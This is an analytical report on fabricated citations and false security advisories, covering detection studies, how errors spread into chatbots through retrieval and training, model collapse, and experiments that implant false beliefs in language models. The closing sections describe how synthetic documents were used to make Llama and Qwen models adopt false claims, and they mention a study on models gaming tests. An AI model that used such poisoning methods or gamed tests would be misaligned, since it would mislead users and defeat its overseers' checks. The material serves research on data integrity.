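Researchers examined the ENISA report because parts of it already looked wrong, so its 5% error share can't represent the agency's other publications. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes a similar case in South Africa, where the government withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. Journalists have much more reason to check a national AI policy or a Big Four report than a small vendor's guide to prompt injection.

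The known errors are also skewed towards those that are easy to check. A reader can test a broken link with one click, and a named organisation can deny a false case study. A story about an unnamed company offers neither check, so invented breaches could be far more common than the published cases suggest.

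## How well readers, reviewers and software catch the errors

People found most of the errors in these cases because they had a reason to look. Reviewers and editors often don't check references, and security experts who judged threat reports without looking anything up did no better than chance. Software can quickly compare references with an index, but a person has to identify the false alarms. Checking whether a real source supports a claim is much harder for both people and software.

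### What researchers say they check

Xu and colleagues audited papers from eight AI and security conferences and also surveyed researchers. They posted the questionnaire on social media and emailed it to 300 randomly chosen authors and committee members from those conferences. They received replies from 97 people and excluded three who claimed both to copy reference entries unchecked and to verify every field meticulously.

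Of the remaining 94 respondents, 41.5% admitted to copying a reference entry from the internet without checking it. This includes anyone who had ever done so, so the figure doesn't necessarily describe a habit. Xu and colleagues present it as a share of authors, although 14 of the 94 had never published a peer-reviewed paper. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3% had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading it.

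Only 30 respondents answered as reviewers. Of these, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, but with so small a sample the true share could easily be anywhere from 59% to 88%. Most of the reviewers (80%) had never suspected a fake reference, but many of them may never have received a paper that contained one. If 1% of papers contain a fake reference, a reviewer who has read 20 papers has an 82% chance of never having received such a paper (0.99²⁰).

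The respondents volunteered, and people who worry about fake citations had more reason to volunteer. About three quarters of respondents called the problem major or critical. People with that concern probably check more carefully than their colleagues. People also tend to exaggerate their own diligence, and 86.7% of respondents said they verify references. Both biases suggest that researchers check less than the survey indicates.

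The paper also states that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates than those who did not. The survey could not have measured this, because its 40 questions were about participants' habits and did not involve checking their papers.

Most respondents (74.5%) thought peer review was bad at catching citation errors, and 91.5% held authors mainly responsible for accuracy. Most (70.2%) also strongly supported automatic checks at submission, and only 3.2% opposed them.

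### Experts judging threat reports

*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether security professionals could recognise false threat intelligence. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The team, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, trained GPT-2 further on security news, CVE records and reports about attacker groups. They then gave it the first sentence of each of 56 real texts and had it write the rest.

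Ten professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each labelled 28 real and 28 generated texts as true or fake. They never saw both a real text and its generated counterpart, and they could not use a search engine.

| Text | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real (280 judgements) | 206 | 74 |
| Generated (280 judgements) | 220 | 60 |

These counts give an accuracy of 47.5%, about the same as guessing. The paper's text gives 36.8%, which doesn't match its counts. The experts accepted about three quarters of both kinds of text, so they seem to have trusted whatever read well. The generated texts they did catch contained more language mistakes, which current models rarely make.

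The ban on searching limits how far the result applies to real work. One generated text described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian and based in Moscow. An analyst who thought to check could correct that in seconds with a search engine.

In the second part of the study, the researchers corrupted a security knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. They gave its extraction software a generated sentence about the SolarWinds hack, a real breach of a network software company. The software recorded "clicks an icon" and "connect the service page" as methods the attackers used. When the researchers queried the database for the attackers' methods, it returned these two false ones alongside two from real reports and did not distinguish between them. This one example shows that the software did not check whether the text was true, but it does not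 show how often false text gets into such databases.

*AuthRank* (2025) describes a defence that ranks passages partly by the credibility of their source. Its test covered five questions about known attacker groups, each with ten false passages planted among about 300 real excerpts. The system answered most of the five correctly. For example, when the planted passages linked the group CozyBear to China, it relied on Wikipedia and gave the right answer. But source ranking would have done little against the false SQLite records, because those came from MITRE and the National Vulnerability Database, which any such system would rank near the top.

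In a newer experiment, reported in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* (Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec, 2025), 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals tried to tell 50 human-written threat descriptions from 50 machine-written ones. Their average accuracy was 49.95%, and nobody exceeded 65%. The researchers had picked the most realistic output of their small model, TinyLlama, so a random selection would have been easier to classify. Participants tended to take technical terms and proper names as signs of a human writer, though a model can easily produce both.

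Some models did far better on the same texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87% right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 85%, while GPT-4o got only 52%. The study's own detector caught every generated text but also flagged 32% of the real ones.

Even a perfect detector of machine writing would not show whether a text is true. SQLite's developers received many correct bug reports from AI tools, and people apparently produced the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. For reference material, it would be more useful to know how often experts catch a false explanation when they can search, read the source code and take their time, but no published experiment seems to have measured this.

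### What gets past moderators and journals

Volunteer moderators, helped by software, screen papers before arXiv posts them. Zhao and colleagues, who estimated invented citations from the rise in unmatched ones, obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of invented citations were in papers the moderators accepted. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped the rest because papers with invented citations tend to have other faults.

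Journals leave most invented citations in the preprints they publish. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented citations were still there. Among medical and biological journals, the least influential tenth had clearly more invented citations and the most influential tenth clearly fewer, but there was no consistent trend among the journals in between.

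The 85.3% figure covers only papers that a journal published, so it excludes preprints that editors rejected because of their references. It therefore shows how rarely authors and journals correct a paper before publication, but not how many bad papers journals reject.

Editors may reject many submissions with problem citations. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's citation checker flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers. However, the company sells the checker, and editors may have rejected many of those submissions for other reasons. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that don't match any published bibliography, then checks the suspicious ones herself. Authors she rejects can't resubmit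 to her journal, but they can submit to one that doesn't check references.

### Penalties for unchecked references

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, set out the terms in posts that FlowingData (2026) reproduces. The evidence can be a hallucinated reference or a leftover remark from the model, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. After the ban, an author must get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will post it. The Next Web calls this the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform.

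The title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* states one objection. A leftover chatbot remark is clear proof of carelessness, but failure to find a reference often isn't. More than half of the citations that Xu and colleagues' program flagged were real works. A mistaken ban would stop a researcher from posting preprints for a year, so moderators, who are already short of time, would have to check each case by hand.

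Nobody seems to have published how many authors arXiv has banned, or whether invented references have become rarer since May. The number of submissions has doubled in two years, and Gault (2026) reports that moderators are struggling to keep up. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's policies, arXiv received 40,363 submissions and almost 9,000 support requests in September 2026. In October it limited each person to two submissions a month. The growth leaves moderators less time per paper to find the evidence that a ban requires. It doesn't show that the ban has failed, because arXiv bans authors for careless papers, not for submitting often.

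Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

### Why a lookup beats a model's judgement

Xu and colleagues also asked each of their 13 models whether 100 references from their audit were real. Half were valid and half were invalid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%. Only Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 beat chance, scoring 56% by rejecting almost every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

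This score is far below chance. Random guessing would get about half of the references right, and reversing all of Claude's answers would have scored 73%, so something about the entries must have led the models to wrong answers. Xu and colleagues don't explain the result, but the choice of entries might. The invalid ones had already got past authors and reviewers, and some invalid entries in the audit, such as the wrong title for AugMix, closely resemble a famous paper. If the valid ones came from the real works that the program had flagged, they were unusually obscure. A model that relied on familiarity would then get both kinds wrong, and might do better on an ordinary reference list. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their search tools may not have worked properly in this test.

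Judging from memory has a more general weakness, though. A model without search can only judge whether a reference resembles the real ones it has learned from, and an invented reference resembles them too because a model built it from the same patterns. A lookup checks whether an independent list contains the reference, however plausible it seems. As Tay points out, ordinary code can do this the same way every time, which makes it easier to audit than a model. A model with working search can also do well, provided it bases its answer on what the index returns.

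The reliability of a lookup depends on the index, and Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists.

False alarms are a problem even for a good checker, because invented references are rare. If 40 of 10,000 references are invented, a checker that catches all 40 but also flags 1% of the real ones will flag about 140 references, about 100 of them real. *Nature* used Grounded AI's checker on more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and its reporters examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, found that 22 were false alarms, and couldn't settle the other 13.

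People still have to decide whether a citation flagged by software is a hallucination. For the AI conference ICLR in 2026, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for checking by hand. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. The organisers rejected those with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how many there were.

### Checking whether a source supports a claim

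A misattributed citation points to a real work, so detecting the error requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall. The checker then has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it fully supports the claim. Tay distinguishes two errors. A tool may cite one retrieved paper for a fact that came from another, which further checks can catch. It may also cite the right paper but overstate its findings, which is harder to detect because the wording can be close to the original.

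Several tools attempt this. Tay describes SemanticCite, which reads the full text and labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncertain. Zhao and colleagues cite two more from January 2026, BibAgent and FACTUM. They still call the problem an open challenge and expect a widening gap between what models can produce and what checkers can detect.

Hirsch and colleagues' method reached 76% agreement with human annotators in 2026. At that rate, a guide with 40 cited claims would get about ten wrong verdicts. That may be accurate enough to show an editor where to look first, but not to approve or reject a guide automatically. The annotators may also have been wrong sometimes, since deciding whether a source "supports" a claim is partly a matter of judgement.

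### The cost of checking

Xu and colleagues spent about $800 on generating references and got 166,876 invented ones, at about half a cent each. Sixteen research assistants then spent a month checking the 2,530 flagged citations, or roughly an hour per citation if they worked full time. At $20 an hour, checking one flagged citation cost about 4,000 times as much as inventing one.

Checking is less hopeless than this comparison makes it look. The program had cleared 99.9% of the 2.2 million citations, so people had to deal only with the rest. A false advisory is as easy to write as a false citation, but there is no index that could clear most of the true advisories, so people have to check each one against the software.

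Part of that work could still be automated. A script could check whether the function and line numbers in an advisory exist in the version it names. This check would have caught three of the six false SQLite advisories that JFrog tested. One of the others cited lines that do exist, and somebody has to understand the code to see that those lines can't cause the claimed error.

Models can help with that step too. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the SQLite records that SUSE gave it. But a maintainer also needs a model that accepts real reports, and SUSE's check did not test that. A checker that called every report fabricated would have done equally well on those records, but would also have dismissed the LibRaw flaw that Red Hat went on to fix.

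## How false security claims spread into search results and training data

A published false claim can reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval or training. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web, finds a page that repeats the claim and passes it on, sometimes within days. In training, a developer includes the page in the training data, and a later model may repeat the claim even without search. In the clearest example of the training route, models learned a nonsense microscopy term that began as a scanning error. The evidence from security is mostly about copying and retrieval.

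### Copies of a false claim

Sixteen AI papers cite the AugMix paper under the same wrong title, apparently because a widely used export button supplied it. Xu and colleagues list nine other invalid titles that recur in the conference papers they audited. One of them, "DeepIP: Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property Protection With Passports", is about protecting AI models from theft and appears in three papers, at USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NeurIPS.

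The ten titles account for 48 of the 739 invalid citations in the audit, or 6.5%. The list may omit other titles that appear only twice, but repetition within these conferences seems to explain a small part of the invalid citations. Shared tools probably spread more errors than copying from paper to paper. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly took references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and only 4.8% from other papers. Xu and colleagues did trace one error from a paper at a leading conference to later papers that repeated it.

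News syndication can spread a claim much faster. GPTZero found that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried a Canberra Times article that cited EY's report on loyalty fraud. GPTZero does not say which of EY's claims the article used. If the article used a false one, a search would return dozens of newspaper pages that all depend on the same report.

The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks also stayed online after MIT Sloan took down the working paper it came from. In September 2025, SecureWorld reported that AI had powered 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) that attackers had used AI in 80.8% of the "cases investigated", although the working paper had not examined whether any particular attack used AI. SecureWorld's article still had no correction in March 2026, and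 neither did a syndicated copy of Rosenquist's post in June.

### Corrections that leave the claim in place

Red Hat corrected its pages on the fictitious SQLite flaws but kept the original descriptions. In mid-August 2026, nearly two weeks after MITRE rejected the records, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* still began with "A flaw was found in SQLite" and described how a remote attacker could exploit it. A statement underneath said SQLite's developers had confirmed that the record was fictitious. Below that, the page listed the harm such a flaw could cause, including letting an attacker run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51304* had the same layout.

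Anyone who reads the whole page will learn that the flaw is not real. But retrieval software often splits pages into passages and gives the model only those that best match the question. A question about use-after-free flaws in SQLite matches the description of the supposed flaw more closely than the statement rejecting it, so the model could receive the false claim without the correction. Red Hat could largely prevent this by putting the rejection in the first sentence.

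The security company Wiz also repeats a rejected claim on its page about another record from the batch. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294*, which is labeled as AI-generated, describes the record as rejected in its first sentence. It then retells the supposed mechanism, with function names, and warns readers not to treat it as accurate. The page also gives a probability of about 0.145% that attackers will exploit the flaw, which is meaningless because the flaw doesn't exist.

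The correction was also overstated as it spread. According to the Wiz page, which cites another outlet, the Dutch and German cybersecurity agencies withdrew their advisories after determining that language models had fabricated the flaws. The Dutch centre had said only that this was very probable.

### Index entries for works that do not exist

A listing in Google Scholar does not prove that a paper exists, though Information Matters notes that many researchers assume it does. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that a citation index collects papers, extracts their reference lists, and tries to match each reference to a paper it already holds. When Google Scholar finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION" and usually without a link to a text. This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but an invented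 work can get an entry in the same way.

Tay's example is a nonexistent paper on data in education, credited to two real researchers. The paper's entry had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have made the original mistake. But these papers come from very poor sources, and Tay warns that their dates may also be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues audited four collections and measured the share of references that they could not match to a real publication but that already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four. Some of these references must be to real but obscure works, but that was also true before 2024, so it can't easily explain the rise.

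The entries also make invented references harder to count. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed that several papers had cited it. An invented reference that enough authors had copied would pass this check, so their estimate would miss the most widely copied ones.

Tay writes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which supply many academic search tools, don't seem to create entries for unmatched references. But if their matching rules are too loose, they can link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. The index then counts a citation that the real paper never received, and the invented reference looks genuine.

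### Uptake through retrieval

When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent education paper, it replied that the paper existed. As proof, it pointed to a real web page from its search results, which belonged to another journal article that had cited the same nonexistent paper. The model had treated that citation as evidence that the paper existed. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the reference as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

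GPTZero reports a similar problem with EY's report. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for the average time it takes to detect loyalty fraud, and all three used the report in their answers. The chatbots probably retrieved the report rather than learning it in training, since they cited it and EY had published it only in December 2025. The evidence is thin because GPTZero shows only one question per chatbot and doesn't explain what was wrong with EY's figure for detection time. The test is better evidence that the chatbots retrieved an unreliable report than that they repeated a false claim.

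An experiment in medicine gives a better idea of how fast false claims spread. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it. In the preprints, they thanked a colleague on the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one they said the whole paper was made up. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "relatively rare", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

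Some of these answers are weak evidence because the questions already named the disease, and models often accept a false name and invent details to go with it, as Dasu and colleagues found with software packages. Answers to questions that described only the symptoms are much stronger evidence, because a model could hardly have produced the word "bixonimania" by chance. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out allergies and other common causes and mentioned screens and blue light.

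Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how web text gets into models through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. But the first answers appeared within a few months, and developers usually need longer than that to collect a corpus, train a model and release it. Copilot also searched the web before answering. Retrieval is therefore the more likely route, at least for the early answers. Asking the same questions with search switched off could have shown which route the text took, but neither account mentions such a test.

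A peer-reviewed paper later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the chatbots treat it as more credible. That is plausible, since a journal article looks like a better source than a blog, but she did not describe comparing the chatbots' answers before and after the citation.

The preprint server has since removed both papers. Taking down a source can quickly improve retrieval, because a search tool can't fetch a deleted page. But it doesn't remove the copies, and a search for EY's report could still lead to the newspapers that cited it.

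### Uptake through training

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. Software that digitised their two-column pages joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers listed on Google Scholar.

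Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, as did the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3 had no access to search, so it must have learned the phrase in training.

Where GPT-3 learned the phrase is less certain. Snoswell and colleagues compared what was known about the models' corpora and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. However, GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training data, so the phrase might have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorising it. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that the comparison was possible only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

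The phrase became more common in papers during the 2020s. This is consistent with a loop in which models suggest the phrase to authors, whose papers then enter the next training corpus, but further translation errors could also explain some of the increase. The case shows that models can learn an error and keep producing it, though no language model made the original mistake.

Tay doubts that invented references spread in this way. He argues that each one makes up too small a fraction of a training corpus to be likely to influence what a model writes, though he knew of no study that had tested this. The theory of Kalai and colleagues lends some support to his view. Models are bad at recalling arbitrary facts that appear only once in the corpus, and a false fact should be no easier to recall than a true one.

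The microscopy case only partly answers Tay. GPT-3 learned the phrase even though very few known documents contained it before then. But Snoswell and colleagues prompted the model with the surrounding text of the original papers, which is a much stronger cue than an ordinary question. A model can store an error and still hardly ever produce it in normal use.

Copying a false claim gives a model more chances to learn it. In July 2026, the false description of CVE-2026-51302 spread from one GitHub page to at least four vulnerability databases within days. Developers often remove duplicate text from a training corpus, which would eliminate word-for-word copies like the Spanish one, but Red Hat's rewritten version would be more likely to survive.

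### What is in the training corpora

Researchers can search a few corpora directly because their makers have published them. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how many documents in three such corpora support disputed medical claims. In Dolma, the figures included:

| Disputed claim links | Supporting documents | Share in support |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Ivermectin and COVID | 27,000 | 30% |
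| Fluoride and cancer | 5,000 | 61% |
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 330 | 66% |

The vaccine claim has by far the most supporting documents, but most documents on the subject don't support it. Magnet therapy has few supporting documents and even fewer opposing ones. An invented vulnerability in an obscure program probably resembles magnet therapy, since hardly anyone would bother to rebut it. The SQLite records are an exception because SQLite is famous and its founder responded publicly.

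Commercial model developers disclose much less. Snoswell and colleagues write that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data, and that copyright takedowns have hampered attempts to reconstruct it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer removed a particular false page. Common Crawl is public, but most researchers lack the resources to search its millions of gigabytes.

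Keyword filtering is also a poor remedy. Snoswell and colleagues point out that removing every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. Removing every page that mentions CVE-2026-51302 would delete JFrog's analysis along with the false advisory. A filter for badly written text would probably keep both.

Another approach is to estimate how much of the web is machine-written, but detector errors can distort the result. The detector that Pietrzak and colleagues built for threat descriptions caught every machine-written text but flagged 32% of the human ones. If a detector with those error rates flagged half of a sample of web pages, the true machine-written share s would satisfy s + 0.32 × (1 − s) = 0.5, so s would be only about 26%. This correction assumes that error rates measured on one kind of text hold for the whole web,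 which is unlikely. Pages that a person wrote and a model edited don't fit either category.

Even an accurate estimate of the share of machine-generated text would not show how much of the text is false. Direct estimates of errors, such as Zhao and colleagues' estimates of invented references, are more informative. They note that developers often train models on the open-access papers audited in their study, and warn that future models will learn today's invented references. They did not test whether any model has learned them.

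### Tracing a false security record

The microscopy phrase and the invented disease don't show that a model has learned a fabricated security record in training. The SQLite records would make a good test because MITRE published them on a known date. MITRE reserved the number CVE-2026-51302 in June 2026, so a model whose training data ended before then can't have learned the record's false description. Researchers could ask that model and one with more recent training data about the record, with search switched off for both.

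The later model's answer would have to contain details that a model is unlikely to guess, such as the function sqlite3ReleaseTempReg together with SQLite 3.41, because models can write plausible advisories for numbers they have never seen. The researchers should also ask the model about genuine records from the same week that a similar number of sites had copied. If it can't recall those either, its failure to describe the false record is weak evidence about filtering. If it does recall the false record, they would need to check whether it also recalls that MITRE rejected it.

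## Training experiments on machine-written and false text

Machine-written text in a training corpus could make later models lose variety and forget rare facts, or teach them a particular falsehood that they then repeat. Experiments have produced both effects. Developers can largely avoid the loss of variety by keeping older text in the corpus. Falsehoods are harder to keep out because models also learn them from human-written text, and labeling a claim as false often doesn't stop models from learning it. But most of these experiments used false text in far higher concentrations than a web corpus would contain by accident.

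### How models lose variety

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a model on real data, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a paper on the same effect in code, they used two kinds of small generative model and OPT, a language model from Meta. Errors built up from one model to the next, and rare events disappeared permanently.

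The cause is easiest to see in a normal distribution, which *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) also uses as an example. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Fit a new normal distribution to them, using their average as its mean and their average squared distance from that mean as its variance. Then draw 100 numbers from the fit and repeat. The average of a sample is always at least as close to the sampled numbers, in squared distance, as the true mean is, so the fit tends to be slightly too narrow. With n numbers per round,

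expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

For n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰).

In about half of all runs, less than 13% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, but the average is 37% because a few runs happen to stay wide. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance, the usual correction for small samples, would keep the average at 100%, but half of the runs would still end below about 36%.

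Rare facts disappear in a similar way. Suppose a model generated statements at random, each in proportion to how often it appeared in the corpus, and this output replaced the corpus with one of the same size. A statement that appeared once would have about a 37% chance of being missing from the next corpus, and it could never return. After ten rounds, about 84% of such statements would be gone, but a statement that originally appeared 100 times would almost certainly remain.

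Much security knowledge, such as the details of a flaw in a small library, is closer to the statement that appeared once. A real model would probably lose such details faster than this imaginary one, because models tend to guess at facts they have seen only once, as the theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts. A wrong version number would then replace the right one in the next corpus.

### What keeping the original text changes

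In these examples, each round discards the original data, which few developers would do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, shows that the error stays within a fixed limit when each round's output is added to all the earlier data.

The arithmetic is simple for a model that estimates only an average, from data with a variance of 1. If each round uses only n new numbers from the latest fit, it adds an error with variance 1/n, and after G rounds the total is G/n. If each round instead averages all the data so far, the new numbers make up only 1/k of the data in round k, so they add only 1/(k²n). The total is

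(1/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²) < (π²/6)/n ≈ 1.64/n

however many rounds follow. The same constant appears in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). With 100 numbers per round, the typical error of the estimate starts at 0.10. After 100 rounds it reaches 1 if each round replaces the data, but only about 0.13 if the data accumulate.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, but it uses a different definition of collapse. It reports that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) adds that, in this line of work, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether a model trained on the mixture keeps improving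 as it would on real data. A model's error could stay bounded even if the model doesn't keep improving in this way. *Position* (2025), a paper on the disputed meaning of the term, also warns against misreading an earlier proof that enough real data prevents collapse as proof that less real data would cause it.

Later work has not settled how much real text is enough. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, and found that output stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. The data came from a simple mathematical distribution, so the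 90% figure can't serve as a rule for text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the real share has to stay high enough and that a collapsed model can hardly recover.

An old corpus preserves only the facts it contains. It will not cover a flaw discovered in 2026, so developers would need to keep the original CVE record and advisory along with any machine-written summaries.

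Filtering out synthetic text could also help, and *Context Collapse* lists it as a remedy. However, this requires a reliable way to recognise such text, and it would also remove the many correct bug reports that AI tools write. Another option is to have a model select the best outputs for the next round of training. Research summarised in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* found that this pushes later models towards the kind of output the selecting model rates highly. If that model gives high ratings to explanations that sound right, it will keep plausible false ones.

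### Repeated training in security research

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested model collapse in *Chasing Shadows*, a review of mistakes in security research. They trained a small code model on 50,000 Python samples, had it write 50,000 new ones, trained the next version on those, and continued for ten generations. They used the version trained on real code to measure the output's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. Both the average perplexity and its spread rose over the generations.

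The later code was therefore less and less like the original, but the test did not measure whether it still worked or was secure. The experiment also replaced all the data in each round, which is the worst case. Evertz and colleagues suggest that collapse could lead models to write more vulnerabilities and detect fewer, which is plausible but untested. They judged that 10 of the 72 security and software engineering papers they reviewed (13.9%) were exposed to this problem.

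### Implanting a false fact

A model can lose variety or learn a falsehood without the other happening. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the second problem in *Believe It or Not* by trying to implant 24 false claims. For each claim, a model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the result, one claim at a time.

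The researchers counted a claim as a belief only if the model did more than repeat it. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, and checked whether its answers assumed the higher temperature. They also told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity.

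Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words). For plausible claims, showing the model a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well. How firmly the model held a claim depended on the type of claim:

| Type of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Probes could not tell any of these from true statements |
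| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | The model usually defended the claim, but probes detected it |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model used the claim in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise it |

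The probe results come from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, that learned 20 false claims at once. Even the untrained model often favoured the false claims about recent events, because the researchers had chosen surprising true events and written false versions in which those events didn't happen.

An invented breach said to have happened last month belongs in the first row, because no earlier text contradicts it and hardly anyone publishes an article to say that a breach did not happen. The false advice about temperature and prompt injection is closer to the third row.

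The apparent credibility of the source made no clear difference to belief when Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, fictional ones or none at all. Belief depended much more on whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly. If training on web text works the same way, a model could learn a false claim from an obscure blog as easily as from a government database, provided that enough pages repeat it.

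A model trained on paraphrases of one text answered direct questions about the false claim much like a model trained on varied documents, but it was less likely to use the claim in related tasks. Larger models adopted false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, so scale alone does not seem to protect against false text.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared this kind of training with giving a model the false claim in its prompt. For each of 25 claims, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 documents. When the original model accepted a claim in its prompt, it nearly always cited the prompt as its source. The trained copies usually presented the claim as their own knowledge and maintained it more often when a user objected. Someone checking a chatbot's answer may therefore have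 a link to the source of a false claim it retrieved, but not of one it learned in training.

The trained copies also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river. Sutradhar and Roger did not test software packages or CVE numbers, but a model with this weakness might be more likely to accept made-up ones.

Implanted claims do not always change a model's behaviour as intended. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented gaming a test as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would keep a model that later learned to game tests from misbehaving in other ways. According to the paper's title, this failed. The implanted claim was partly a value judgement, so the result is weaker evidence about claims concerning dates, version numbers or attack mechanisms.

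### The effect of true text on the same subject

In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the documents about a claim all supported it. On the web, false claims often compete with true ones. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained four models of between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of false statements. With 10% false statements, the models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. With 50%, they did so in 27 to 33%, and with 90% or more, in over 55%. (The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50 to 100%.)

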